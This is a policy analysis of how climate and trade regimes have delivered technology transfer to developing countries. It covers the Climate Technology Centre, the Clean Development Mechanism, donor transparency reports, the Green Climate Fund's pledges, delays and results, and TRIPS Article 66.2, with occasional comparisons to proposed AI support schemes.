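Ghana asked the Centre to help it forecast drought. A request like this starts with a local body, such as a farm ministry or water agency, which describes the problem to the national designated entity, the office each government names to deal with the Centre. If that office approves, it submits the request. The Centre's staff check that the request is eligible and fits the country's climate plans, agree on a plan of work with the applicant, and choose an organisation to carry it out. For Ghana, they chose UNEP-DHI, a water research centre in Denmark, which worked on a drought early-warning system.

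The Centre pays the experts, so the government receives their help but no cash. The usual ceiling for one project has been about $250,000, which covers a feasibility study, a draft regulation, a piece of software or a training course, but not a factory or a licence to a valuable patent. If the study recommends equipment, the country has to make a new application to a bank or a climate fund. Yu calls the gap between what countries say they need and the money that reaches them the central problem. He proposes a formal route from the Centre to the funds and wants the Centre to stay involved after it has delivered its advice.

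UNEP reported in early 2026, when it was bidding to go on running the Centre, that the Centre had raised $117.26 million, answered over 450 requests and helped 115 countries since 2013. That is about $9 million a year, or roughly $1 million per country over the whole period. It comes to about $260,000 per request if all the Centre's staff and meetings are included. The Centre's yearly income is less than one ten-thousandth of the goal rich countries set in 2009 of raising $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries.

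The Centre's work is also slow. It has about 130 projects at different stages and completes about 30 a year, according to UNFCCC's *Evaluation of proposals for hosting the Climate Technology Centre* (2026). At that rate, its current projects would take more than four years to finish.

These counts are probably accurate, but they show little about what changed afterwards. UNEP describes the results as "measurable" and "sustained", but the measures in its summary are mostly requests answered, countries reached and partners recruited. Yu criticizes the whole mechanism for counting workshops instead of tracking whether countries put technology to use. The 2026 evaluation didn't fill this gap because, although the panel rated UNEP's bid highly, by design it relied only on what the bidders had written about themselves.

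The first of two independent reviews, carried out by the accounting firm Ernst & Young in 2017, found that the Centre's services matched what countries wanted but that its funding was too small and too uncertain. Developing countries were still making the same complaint about funding in 2025. One reason is that governments set up the Centre outside the convention's own budget, so the organisation that runs it must raise the money, according to UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre*. Rich countries therefore have no duty to finance the Centre, even though they have a duty to finance technology transfer.

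The UN's new network of AI training centres could easily end up in the same position. An AI centre that followed the climate treaties' model would be useful to a ministry that wanted a translation tool for its clinics. It would not give a country large-scale computing power, and few governments would accept inspectors in exchange for $250,000 worth of advice.

### What the carbon market moved

The Clean Development Mechanism did not require projects to use foreign technology, but it may have transferred more technology than schemes that imposed a duty to do so. Governments created it under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that capped rich countries' emissions. A wind farm in India or a chemical plant in China could earn credits by keeping emissions below what they otherwise would have been, and companies in Europe or Japan bought the credits to help meet their own limits. Each developer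 had to file a design document describing the project's technology, and researchers later used these documents to see how often equipment or knowledge had come from abroad.

In 2008 the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Matthieu Glachant and Yann Ménière examined the 644 projects that the scheme had registered by May 2007. They found that 43 per cent involved a transfer of technology from abroad, and that these projects accounted for 84 per cent of the expected emission cuts. The second share is much larger because a few very large projects, which destroyed potent industrial gases at chemical plants, nearly all used imported equipment.

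The following year the same team compared the four countries that hosted about three-quarters of the projects. Transfer took place in 68 per cent of projects in Mexico, 59 per cent in China, 40 per cent in Brazil and 12 per cent in India. India's low figure is not necessarily a failure, because its companies could already supply much of the equipment, which is what transfer is meant to make possible. In a larger study of 3,296 projects, published in 2009, Stephen Seres, Erik Haites and Kevin Murphy found transfer in 36 per cent of projects, which accounted for 59 per cent of the emission cuts. They also found that imports became less common as a country gained experience with a type of project.

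The method has weaknesses. Developers wrote the design documents before building anything, and they had reason to exaggerate because some host governments favored projects that brought in new technology. The researchers generally counted a purchase of foreign machinery as a transfer, whether or not anyone local learned to build or repair it. The documents also can't show whether the company would have bought the machine anyway.

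In a 2016 study for the European Commission, Germany's Öko-Institut judged that 85 per cent of the Clean Development Mechanism projects it covered were unlikely to have produced emission cuts that were correctly counted and would not have happened without the carbon credits. If a project would have gone ahead without the credits, the technology it imported would have arrived anyway.

Projects were also unevenly distributed. Investors went where there were factories to clean up and firms able to run the equipment, so most LDCs hosted few projects or none. After 2012 demand for credits collapsed, which removed the reason to start new projects. A scheme that paid AI companies for each unit of service they delivered in developing countries would probably favour India, Brazil and Indonesia similarly, unless its designers set aside a share for poorer countries.

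Ordinary trade has spread more clean technology than either the Centre or the carbon market. Renewables made up more than 85 per cent of the power capacity that the world added last year, according to *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026). Simon Stiell, who heads the convention's secretariat, credits UN cooperation with much of the progress on climate since 2015. That is partly right, since national targets helped to create the demand that made solar panels cheap. But Chinese manufacturers make most of the panels, and China never had a duty under Article 4.5 to share them. A household in Pakistan that buys panels gets cheap electricity but does not learn how to make them. Open-weight AI models from China have spread in much the same way.

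### What rich countries reported

Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries had to file their first biennial transparency reports by the end of 2024, including a section on the technology support they had provided. Li found that of the 32 developed countries that had filed by December 2025, 28 included a section on technology and 23 attached the standard table of activities. The South Centre sides with developing countries in these negotiations, and Li's language is sometimes severe. But the most damaging numbers in the review come from the convention's own secretariat, which published a summary of all the reports in November 2025.

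The rich countries reported 1,483 activities in support of technology, but for 595 of them, or 40 per cent, they did not say whether the activity was finished, under way or planned. Of the other 888, about 45 per cent were under way and two activities were planned, which leaves about 490 finished, a third of the total.

The reports were meant to show how much support reached developing countries, but their figures can't show this. Li goes too far in concluding that nearly half of the support claimed had not yet arrived. An unfinished project may already have delivered some of its support, as a five-year training programme in its third year has already trained people. The reported status of projects also describes 2021 and 2022, the years that most of the reports cover, and many projects have probably finished since. As Li acknowledges, governments did not have to update the status before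 filing, even if they knew that a project was over.

Li finds four other deficiencies, and the reporting rules cause most of them. The rules are full of phrases such as "to the extent possible" and "if available", the same problem as in Article 4.5. A government can therefore leave out the difficult parts of its report without breaking the rules.

Countries also use at least five different methods to decide what counts as technology transfer. The United States tags projects across the whole government using set definitions. New Zealand's simpler system sorts them into hard and soft technology. Other governments search project files for keywords, or pick examples that reflect well on them. Because these methods count different things, adding their results together would not give a meaningful total.

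A third problem is that governments report money and technology in separate tables, which often do not match. In the finance tables, a government only has to answer yes or no to whether a payment supported technology transfer. A reader who finds a solar project in the technology table may not be able to find its cost in the finance table.

The reports also describe strategies and projects at length but contain little about results. Germany listed 19 research projects in one programme, worth about €32 million, and Australia counted more than 1,500 agricultural research projects. These projects may have been excellent, but the reporting rules do not require countries to state how many farmers planted a new crop variety or whether the equipment still works.

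All of this information is old when it appears. Reports published in late 2024 and 2025 mostly covered 2021 and 2022, a delay of two to three years. That delay is inconvenient for a government choosing an irrigation system, but it would make reports on AI nearly useless, because the models a donor shared at the start of the period would be obsolete before anyone read about them.

Expert teams review each report and can point out that a table is incomplete, but the rules bar them from judging whether a country's support is adequate. Governments also question one another about their reports in a public session, but in the rounds held so far they have not seriously discussed technology. Li notes that reviewers can still establish facts without judging adequacy, and suggests making use of this when governments revise the rules, which they must do by 2028.

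The figures can be very misleading. One chart in the secretariat's summary shows more support going to Africa and to Asia and the Pacific than the countries there reported receiving or needing. According to Li, donors and recipients were listing different sets of projects, so the totals can't be compared.

The system has had more success in collecting reports. By November 2026 governments had filed 140 first reports and experts had completed 112 reviews, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft statement for that month's climate conference. The second round is due on 31 December. The United States filed a report in the first round but left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

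A few donors explain in their reports that direct work on technology is not their main form of support, and others that they have trouble tracking it. Many say they have moved from one-way transfer towards joint research, in which partners fit a technology to local needs. The older reporting rules also acknowledge that governments know little about what private companies do abroad, so the tables may leave out a good deal of transfer.

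Some of this is persuasive, since joint research may well teach people more than a shipment of machines does. But the rules would allow a donor that believes this to count the researchers it trained.

Several donors also make companies share the cost. Austria requires a company in its partnership programme to at least match the public money, and between 2021 and 2024 Lithuania raised the private share from 30 to 50 per cent. Cost-sharing makes a small aid budget go further and gives the company a reason to make the project work. It also steers support towards places where the company expects to earn its money back, as the carbon market did.

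### From Belém to Antalya

In November 2025, at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, governments agreed on the Belém Technology Implementation Programme, which will run until at least 2034. It is meant to help developing countries get the technologies they have identified as priorities. Its five elements are solving problems at each stage from research to use, strengthening national innovation systems, building technology into national policies, training officials to write proposals that funders will accept, and finding money and other support.

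Yu calls the programme the most significant mandate in recent years for moving from discussion to practice. He suggests an "accelerator" that would turn countries' priorities into proposals fit for funding, and new reporting that would track whether the technology gets used. Governments have not agreed to these proposals. Li is less enthusiastic about the programme, pointing out that it helps carry out existing commitments but creates no new duties for developed countries. The first global dialogue under it will take place in June 2027, according to UNFCCC's *Outcomes of the Belém Climate Change Conference*, about 19 months after the programme began.

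Governments at Belém also agreed to keep the Centre going until the end of 2041, with revised functions from 2027, and opened a competition to run it. Of the 22 organisations and groups that applied, six supplied the required information, and the evaluation panel shortlisted UNEP and a joint bid from two other UN agencies. In June 2026 negotiators drafted a decision to make UNEP the host for five years, renewable twice.

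Negotiators could not agree on who should pay. UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), the draft they produced, contains two versions of the funding paragraph. One invites governments "in a position to do so" to contribute, alongside banks, companies and charities. The other invites developed countries to give "adequate, predictable and sustained" money, which developing countries have long asked for. In both versions, "invites" is weaker than the "shall" in the 1992 convention.

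COP31 took place in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 and ended two days late, on 22 November, without its main political statement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. In a Third World Network account, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. The conference also left a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation finance undecided.

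Technology fared better because it was on a separate track. Governments adopted seven decisions on it, the most important of which settled who would host the Centre. Stiell accurately described the outcome as stronger "institutional arrangements" for technology, but the conferences in Marrakesh, Poznań and Cancún had also produced institutional arrangements.

UNEP's budget for the Centre is $106.2 million over the next five years. UNEP has offered $3.48 million in cash, including money from the Adaptation Fund, and $1.33 million in kind, and it has to raise nearly all the rest. If donors keep giving at the average rate since 2013, the Centre will receive about $45 million in that time, less than half of what it plans to spend.

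## How well has the Green Climate Fund worked?

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, rich countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. In return, developing countries were to cut emissions through "meaningful mitigation actions" and let others check their progress. The governments agreed that a significant portion of the money should flow through a new fund, which became the Green Climate Fund.

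### The $100 billion goal

The OECD, whose members include most of the donors, keeps the most widely used tally. By its count, rich countries raised $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. They passed the goal in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion.

Oxfam put the true value of 2022 climate finance at between $28 billion and $35 billion. The OECD counts loans at face value, and loans made up more than two-thirds of the public money that year. Oxfam counts only a loan's grant equivalent, the part that amounts to a gift because the terms are easier than a bank's. It also discounts projects that have climate as a secondary aim. The Green Climate Fund also calculates the grant equivalent of its donors' loans. Its *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) lists France's €285 million loan in the first funding round as $381 million at face value and $105 million in grant equivalent.

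Others have made harsher estimates. In 2015 India's finance ministry accepted $2.2 billion of the roughly $62 billion the OECD had counted for 2014, because it recognised only what dedicated climate funds had paid out. In 2023 the charity CARE estimated that only about 7 per cent of the climate finance reported over the previous decade was additional to the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

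Oxfam's figure better measures what rich countries gave up, while the OECD's better measures how much money moved. A loan can suit a solar plant that will earn revenue, but it is a poor way to pay for a sea wall, which earns none. The Copenhagen text allows either count because it let the money come from public and private sources and did not say how to value a loan. It also assigned no country a share of the total to provide, so no government was accountable for the two missed years.

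At the 2024 conference in Baku, governments replaced the previous climate finance goal with at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developed countries are to "take the lead", which is looser than promising to pay, and developing countries may contribute if they wish. Governments also called on everyone, including private investors, to raise $1.3 trillion a year. They noted the rising cost of adaptation and the importance of grants but did not reserve an amount for adaptation (Watson, Schalatek and Evéquoz, 2026, *Climate Finance Thematic Briefing*). They agreed to try to triple the UN climate funds' yearly payments from 2022 levels by 2030.

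The Green Climate Fund has been a small part of climate finance. In 2022 its board approved $1.42 billion for projects, less than in previous years because money was running short, according to the tracker Climate Funds Update (2023). The approvals equalled about 1 per cent of the climate finance the OECD counted that year.

### An equal board and voluntary money

The Fund's board has 24 members, 12 from developed countries and 12 from developing ones, with one seat each for the LDCs and the small island states. The fund set up under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, already had an equal board. At the World Bank, a country's votes depend largely on its shareholding. The Green Climate Fund's members try to decide by consensus, but if they fail, a four-fifths majority can decide, so on a full board at least eight members from each side have to agree. The equal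 board is probably the Fund's most attractive feature for a government that wants a voice as well as money, as the Congolese foreign minister did at the Security Council.

The Fund's board decides how to spend the money but cannot make anyone pay. Governments pledge voluntarily in funding rounds that now last four years. A pledge becomes firm when the donor signs a contribution agreement. The donor then pays in instalments, in cash or in promissory notes that the Fund cashes as it needs the money.

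The Fund's accredited institutions bring proposals to its board and then carry out the projects. By July 2026 the board had accredited 177 institutions. Of these, 58 were international, such as the United Nations Development Programme, and 119 were national or regional bodies from developing countries, such as KCB Bank in Kenya and the Cook Islands' finance ministry. The Fund calls the national and regional bodies direct access entities, because a country that has one can apply without going through a foreign agency.

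The following figures, in billions of dollars, run to 31 July 2026. Donors' money is at the exchange rates set for each round.

| Round | Pledged | Confirmed | Paid in by donors | Approved for projects | Paid out to projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | about 5.6 | – |
| 2020–2023 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.8 | about 7.9 | – |
| 2024–2027, so far | 10.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 | about 6.9 | – |
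| Total | 29.7 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 20.4 | 6.9 |

The last column has only a total because payments continue from one round into the next. Projects run for seven years on average, and the Fund pays in instalments.

Donors have paid in more than three times as much as projects have received, so a shortage of cash cannot explain most of the wait. Much, but not all, of the gap is normal for long projects. Projects the board approved before May 2022 have received about $5.3 billion of their $10 billion, while those approved since have received $1.6 billion of $10.4 billion.

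### Broken pledges

The first row of the table shows pledges as fully paid only because the Fund has removed the unpaid part of the American pledge. The United States pledged $3 billion in 2014 and eventually paid $2 billion. A December 2023 list, reposted by Public Now (2024), puts first-round pledges at $10.3 billion. The Fund's current list puts them at $9.3 billion and shows the American pledge as $2 billion, paid in full. The older lists are therefore needed to measure how well donors keep their pledges.

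The United States also pledged $3 billion for the current round, in December 2023, and paid none of it. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the $4 billion still unpaid from both pledges, according to e-mc2.gr's *After US cuts cash, Green Climate Fund head urges others to step up*. In January 2026 the Treasury announced that the United States was withdrawing from the Fund and giving up its board seat. The country had paid $2 billion of the $6 billion it pledged, all under Presidents Obama and Biden. Payments stopped under Trump, and no board rule could have prevented that.

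Britain then cut a pledge it had already signed. On 12 May 2026 its government told the Fund that it would give £815 million in the current round instead of £1,623 million. The amendment took effect on 18 August, so the table does not include it. The cut is about $1 billion, equal to 70 per cent of what the board approved in 2022. Britain had already paid in £655 million, so it has £160 million left to give. The GCF Observer Network's *Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026) calls this the first time a donor has failed to honour a signed agreement. The network, which represents civil society groups that follow the board, notes that no Fund policy provides for such a cut. There also appears to be no penalty for one in the Fund's policies.

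Changes in exchange rates have also reduced the dollar value of pledges to the Fund, though less visibly. Japan's first pledge of 154 billion yen counted as $1.5 billion in 2014 and would be worth $978 million at July 2026 rates. The Fund made its first currency hedges in August 2026, and they cover less than a tenth of its exposure on uncashed promissory notes.

The money available for new projects nevertheless rose in 2026. In July the board adopted a new "risk-based" method of calculating how much it can commit, which added more than $4 billion for the current round. The method presumably keeps a smaller reserve against late payments and unfavorable exchange rates, so further donor cuts would be more dangerous.

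In July 2026, the board launched fundraising for the next round, which will run from 2028 to 2031, after an argument over who should pay (Chatterjee, *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles*, 2026). Developed countries wanted more countries to contribute. The French member regretted that wealthy Gulf states had pledged nothing in the current round, and the Saudi member replied that climate finance should reflect historical emissions (GCFWatch, *Daily Updates*, 2026). Both had a case, since Saudi Arabia is richer than several donors, but most of the carbon dioxide already in the air came from countries that industrialised earlier. A few developing countries do contribute, and South Korea's pledge of $300 million for the current round is by far the largest.

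The outlook for the Green Climate Fund is not good. The Global Environment Facility, which shares some of its donors, raised only $3.9 billion in April 2026, its smallest round in 20 years, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026).

### From idea to first payment

In the year to July 2026, the Fund's board approved Chad's first single-country project, worth $25 million. It will help farmers and herders adapt to a harsher climate and restore more than 101,000 hectares of land. Acted, a French aid organisation, submitted the proposal under the simplified procedure, which the Fund created in 2017 for smaller, low-risk projects. The times below are averages for projects approved in the year to July 2026, not figures for Chad's project.

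An institution usually starts by sending a concept note, a short outline of the project, to the Fund's staff in South Korea. Staff now reply within two months on average, down from more than two years. The institution then writes a full proposal, with a feasibility study, a budget, and assessments of risks to local people and of the effects on women. The Fund can help pay for this work, and its 129 preparation grants and services have averaged about $620,000. The government office named to deal with the Fund must also confirm that it has no objection.

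Staff then appraise the proposal, a panel of independent technical experts reviews it, and the board votes. The simplified procedure takes 9.1 months from full proposal to vote, and the ordinary one takes 11.6 months. But the simplified procedure is slower overall, taking 37.8 months from concept note to vote, compared with 34.1 months for the ordinary one.

After the vote, lawyers settle a contract and the institution meets any conditions the board set. For projects approved since 2024, the first payment has come an average of 6.3 months after approval under the simplified procedure and 10.1 months under the ordinary one. Adding the averages gives about 44 months by either route. The true figure is higher because the averages exclude projects still waiting for a first payment, which make up 34 per cent of simplified projects and 44 per cent of ordinary ones. If a grant of AI computing time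 took as long, several generations of models would come out before the country that applied could use it.

In its 2026 annual report to the members of the climate convention, the Green Climate Fund attributes only 10 or 11 months of the time before the vote to its staff and technical panel. Institutions use most of the rest to write and revise proposals, and many are applying for the first time. This defence is fair up to a point, but the Fund decides how much a proposal must contain, so it is partly responsible for how long one takes to write.

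The Fund's main reform is a promise, in place since January 2025, that its staff will finish their own reviews of new projects within nine months. Of 39 full proposals received by July 2026, staff had processed 16 in time, another 22 were on schedule and one was late. This is an improvement on the two-year wait for a first reply. But the nine months exclude the time an institution spends on the full proposal, so a country can still wait three years for a project the Fund counts as on time.

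### What the evaluators found on speed

The head of the Fund's Independent Evaluation Unit reports to the board, not to the staff whose work the unit judges. In 2025 the unit evaluated the simplified procedure, following up its 2020 review of the pilot. It found that applicants could no longer distinguish the simplified procedure from the ordinary one, and the timings above support that finding. It recommended ending the procedure in its current form and designing a new route for vulnerable countries. The Fund replies that it has extended the simplifications to everyone, which is partly why the two procedures now look alike.

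The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *A Synthesis Study on the Green Climate Fund* (2025) gathers existing evidence from nearly 130 documents to prepare for a broader review of the Fund, due in early 2027. The evaluators gave their top grade for strength of evidence to the finding that the Fund's partners see its approval process as "bureaucratic, lengthy, inconsistent and non-transparent". People in Latin America told them that they felt overwhelmed, and complained of language barriers and the time difference with South Korea, where the Fund is based. Some institutions that could bring in private investors stay away because the Fund has a reputation for slowness.

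The top grade requires support from at least one of the unit's own evaluations, so the study partly repeats the unit's earlier conclusions. It also records partners' opinions, which tend to lag behind reforms. The evaluators saw signs of improvement in a recent survey, although many direct access entities still found the application process a barrier. The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *IEU Synthesis on Access in the GCF* (2024) opens by acknowledging that access "has become somewhat inscrutable", even though the fund was created partly to make access easier.

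In March 2026 the board acted on a frequent complaint by choosing Panama City, Amman, Nairobi, Abidjan and Suva as sites for regional offices, which will open once the host governments have signed agreements.

### Who receives the money

The Institute for Policy Studies (2017) reported that only 7 per cent of the Fund's approved money went through direct access entities in 2017, while three international institutions managed more than half. By July 2026 direct access entities had won approval for 101 projects worth $4.44 billion. This was 22 per cent of the approved money, about three times their 2017 share, although they made up two-thirds of the accredited institutions.

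The evaluators give several reasons. Applying costs a small national agency about as much as it costs a development bank, so the cost is a greater burden for the agency. Accreditation also limits how large a project an institution may run, and 71 per cent of the 38 institutions that may run projects above $250 million are international. Direct access projects average $44 million, and other projects about $62 million. National bodies also have fewer staff with experience of climate finance, and accreditation does not solve this lack of absorptive capacity.

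The Fund offers national bodies training and up to $1 million each to prepare for projects. In the year to July 2026, these bodies submitted 18 of the 49 projects that the board approved. The Fund's target for 2024–2027 is for 29 direct access entities to have a first project approved, and 18 had done so.

The Green Climate Fund's published figures don't show exactly how much of its money goes to the least developed countries (LDCs). About 62 per cent of its adaptation money goes to LDCs, small island states and African states, against a target of 50 per cent. This group includes every African country, so a project in Egypt or South Africa counts towards the target as much as one in Chad. The Fund reports that in the latest year 31 per cent of new money went to Africa, 10 per cent to small island states and 3 per cent to LDCs, but the last figure probably covers only LDCs outside Africa.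 The single-country projects that the Fund describes for LDCs such as Madagascar, Uganda, Laos and Mozambique come to about $350 million, or 13 per cent of that year's approvals. The LDCs' full share is higher, since they also take part in regional projects.

These countries also have difficulty getting money from the Fund. In its synthesis, the evaluation unit found that a lack of local experts, slow procedures and high staff turnover at the Fund particularly hampered programmes that prepare LDCs and small island states for funding. The Fund has begun to place its own experts in government offices. By July 2026 it had received 96 requests for experts, 64 of them from LDCs and small island states, and had placed 58 people.

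The Fund has done clearly better on adaptation than other sources of climate finance. It gives adaptation half of its money at face value and 60 per cent in grant equivalent, compared with about 28 per cent of the climate finance the OECD counted for 2022. Flood defences and drought-resistant farming seldom earn enough to repay a loan, so poor countries find it hard to finance them elsewhere. The Fund pays for public adaptation projects mostly with grants. Developing countries had pressed for an even split between adaptation and emission cuts, and the board has kept to it.

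### How much of it transfers technology

According to the Fund, 79 per cent of its 359 projects include technology components. Its staff obtained the figure with an AI tool that tags proposal documents, and a component can be anything from a desalination plant to a phone app for farmers. The tags show that a proposal mentions technology, but not how much funding the technology gets or whether local people will learn to make or repair it. In the latest year, the Fund counted explicit technology components in 30 of 49 projects (61 per cent).

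In Mozambique, the Fund is paying $43.8 million towards 30 to 40 solar mini-grids for rural communities. About €8.9 million of this, a little under a quarter, directly supports training and technology transfer, although the whole project would count as a technology project. This proportion may not hold across the portfolio, but it suggests that the 79 per cent greatly overstates the share of money spent on transfer, for which the Fund has no figure.

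Some projects aim to build local capacity. An Indian development bank is using $25 million to support 100 young climate technology companies, and Madagascar's project trains national researchers to model the effects of climate change on crops. These projects come closer to the technology transfer promised in the 1992 convention than the Climate Technology Centre can with its $250,000 projects.

### Results

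By July 2026 the Fund's projects had cut, avoided or absorbed an estimated 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much greenhouse gas as the world emits in a day. The eventual target for the projects that had reported results was 540 million tonnes. The projects had also put 38.5 million hectares of land and water under better management and reached 377 million people, 283 million of them indirectly.

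These totals come from yearly reports by the institutions that run the projects, and the Fund still has to check some of them. The totals rose quickly in 2025, but the number of projects reporting emission cuts also rose, from 46 to 71. An indirect beneficiary may have received very little. Some of the Fund's other claims are premature. Its annual report states that early warning systems now protect people in 60 countries, but the detailed section shows that this figure counts countries with board-approved projects, many of which have hardly started. In the GCF Observer Network's *15th Report of the GCF to the Conference of the Parties* (2026), a statement to the board, civil society observers complain that the annual report often highlights achievements without the analysis needed to understand them.

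Some individual projects offer firmer evidence. A nearly complete $36 million project in Tuvalu has reclaimed 7.3 hectares of land on the capital's atoll. The Fund says the project protects 60 per cent of the island's population from rising seas and storm surges. The new land is easy to verify, and Tuvalu could hardly have borrowed the money to build it.

The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit also runs impact evaluations, which are meant to separate a project's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. In northern Rwanda, evaluators surveyed households at the beginning, middle and end of a project called Green Gicumbi. The unit reports that farmers adopted better practices and that food security and resilience improved, but that there was less effect on incomes and that male- and female-headed households did not benefit equally. This is better evidence than a count of beneficiaries,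 but the unit has finished such studies for only a few projects. In its synthesis, the unit concludes that evidence of the Fund's impact is "emerging" but incomplete, partly because most projects are young and partly because monitoring has been weak.

Some projects have done harm. The Fund's complaints office, the Independent Redress Mechanism, has handled several cases about a wetland restoration project in Uganda. They concern the drowning of an eight-year-old girl and allegations that people lost land and livelihoods. The parties settled the case about the girl's death. In July 2026 the office opened another case on its own initiative because it judged that the project still endangered people living nearby.

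## What did the patent treaty promise the poorest countries, and what did they get?

The climate treaties promised developing countries technology so that they could help solve a shared problem. In TRIPS, technology was part of a trade. By signing the agreement in 1994, developing countries accepted rules protecting intellectual property that belonged mostly to companies in rich countries. India, for example, had let its drug companies copy foreign medicines if they used a different manufacturing process, and it had to stop by 2005. Technology was one of several reasons developing countries signed, along with better access to rich countries' markets. Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, notes that the WTO acknowledged on its own website that developing countries saw technology transfer as part of the bargain.

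Two of the agreement's general articles mention technology transfer. Under Article 7, protecting intellectual property "should contribute" to innovation and to "the transfer and dissemination of technology". The word "should" makes this a hope, so a country would struggle to win a case on it. Article 8.2 accepts that governments may need to act against patent owners who abuse their rights, or against practices that "adversely affect the international transfer of technology", but only in ways the rest of the agreement allows. The South Centre paper *Towards a Development-Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (Syam, 2026) describes such broad wording as a political compromise that made the agreement more acceptable to developing countries. The rules that protect patent owners are much more exact and include a fixed minimum term for patents, while Article 7 contains no figures.

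The LDCs got a firmer commitment. Only three of them, Bangladesh, Tanzania and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), took much part in the negotiations. In November 1989 Bangladesh presented the group's requests for exemption from the new rules, help in preparing to apply them, and effective transfer of technology. Watal and Caminero (2018), who both worked for the WTO, judge in *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* that the group largely got what it asked for. They are right about the text of the agreement. Brazil went further and asked for a duty on patent owners themselves to pass technology to the countries that protected their patents, but did not get it.

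### What Article 66.2 requires

Article 66.2 requires developed countries to "provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to encourage technology transfer to LDCs, so that these countries can create "a sound and viable technological base".

The duty is binding, has no end date, and lacks the climate convention's escape phrases, such as "as appropriate". But it falls on governments, which own little of the technology, and requires them only to encourage the companies and universities that do. If a government offers a tax break to drug companies that train staff in Malawi and none applies, the government has provided an incentive but Malawi has received nothing. Moon mentions an argument by the legal scholar Carlos Correa that an incentive must also work in practice, but the article does not spell this out. Like the climate convention's Article 4.5, the duty is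 an obligation of conduct, but it is a step further from the result because it requires governments only to influence what others do.

The article also doesn't say how much a rich country must do. A government could argue that one small grant scheme is enough, even one it already had in 1994. Zambia asked whether rich countries had to introduce new laws or measures, and the United States replied in 2000 that a country already in compliance had nothing more to do. That is a reasonable reading of the text, but it means a rich country could meet its obligation without changing anything, while an LDC would eventually have to write a patent law.

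The United Nations' list identifies the recipients, but the donors are harder to identify. WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developed, so Singapore and Qatar can call themselves developing countries and owe the LDCs nothing under this article. Moon noted that the duty might apply to the OECD's 30 members or to all 60 economies that the World Bank then classed as high-income.

The agreement does not define "technology transfer" or "incentives". New Zealand borrowed a United Nations definition that covers equipment, skills, designs and arrangements for production. For a solar pump, these would be the pump itself, a course on repairing it, the engineering drawings, and a joint venture to make it locally. Most governments that reported to the WTO gave no definition, which left them free to count almost any aid project as technology transfer.

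### Eight years to set up reporting

The Council for TRIPS, in which all WTO members sit, is responsible for monitoring compliance. For its first three years it did not discuss Article 66.2 as a separate subject. Bangladesh raised it in passing in September 1997, and nobody answered. In December 1998 Haiti asked how rich countries were carrying it out. The minutes show that delegates linked the subject to another new agenda item, on whether countries that did not yet grant medicine patents were accepting applications for them. Watal and Caminero infer from this that the subject reached the agenda through a deal.

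New Zealand answered Haiti first, and others followed in 1999, mostly by describing their aid programmes. When the WTO's staff summarised these reports in 2000, they usually could not tell whether a programme was for LDCs or for developing countries in general. Only seven governments had mentioned LDCs specifically.

Edward Chisanga, Zambia's delegate, then pressed for better answers, and in 2001 Zambia asked which technologies had been transferred, by what route, which incentives had worked best, and how LDCs could influence the choice. At Doha that November, ministers told the Council to set up a monitoring system. In February 2003 the Council decided that developed countries must report every year, with a full report every third year, on their incentives, how these worked in practice, and which firms were eligible. The LDCs also wanted to see the terms of the transfers. The European Communities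 (now the EU) objected that many licences are confidential and that nobody keeps a list of them, so the decision exempts confidential business information.

The first reports under the new rules reached the Council in November 2003, almost nine years after the agreement took effect. The Council was supposed to review the reporting system after three years, but Watal and Caminero found that it had not done so by 2018.

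### Moon's count

Suerie Moon, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, read all 56 reports (830 pages) that 21 countries and the European Communities had submitted from 1999 to 2007. She couldn't directly observe whether Article 66.2 had changed a government's mind, so she listed the evidence she would expect if it had: all the developed countries would report regularly, their programmes would target LDCs, involve technology and transfer some of it, and some reports would name the article as a reason for a new policy.

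Governments had reported 292 separate programmes, of which 90 (31 per cent) were aimed at LDCs that belonged to the WTO. Technology transfer was part of 64 of those 90, so 22 per cent of all the programmes did what the article describes. Including LDCs outside the WTO raises this to 84 programmes, or 29 per cent. Only Sweden said that one of its programmes resulted directly from the article.

Some of the other entries had little to do with technology transfer to LDCs. Spain listed a database of Spanish-language patents that it had given to Latin American countries, none of them an LDC. Germany listed an investment programme open to any developing country, and said that it gave LDCs no special advantages. Australia reported about $300 million of help with governance but identified no technology in it. Ireland said that it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its aid for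 basic needs left countries better able to benefit from transfers by others.

Reporting was also irregular. Nine of the OECD's 30 members had never submitted a report of their own, although the European Communities' report arguably covered five of them. A third of the countries that did report had done so in four or fewer of the nine years.

The study has limits, most of which Moon sets out. It counts programmes, so a scholarship counts the same as a factory. Governments gave budgets for only half the programmes, and those budgets often covered a whole aid scheme, so she could not add up the money. She also had no record of what governments were doing before 1995. The article could therefore have had effects that the reports do not show.

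Moon's broad definition of technology transfer probably also made the results look better than they were. It included support for primary schools. It also included training in patent law, which critics say can hinder transfer by encouraging stricter protection than the treaty requires. Using a narrower definition, Correa concluded from the 2006 reports that developed countries had generally failed to meet the obligation.

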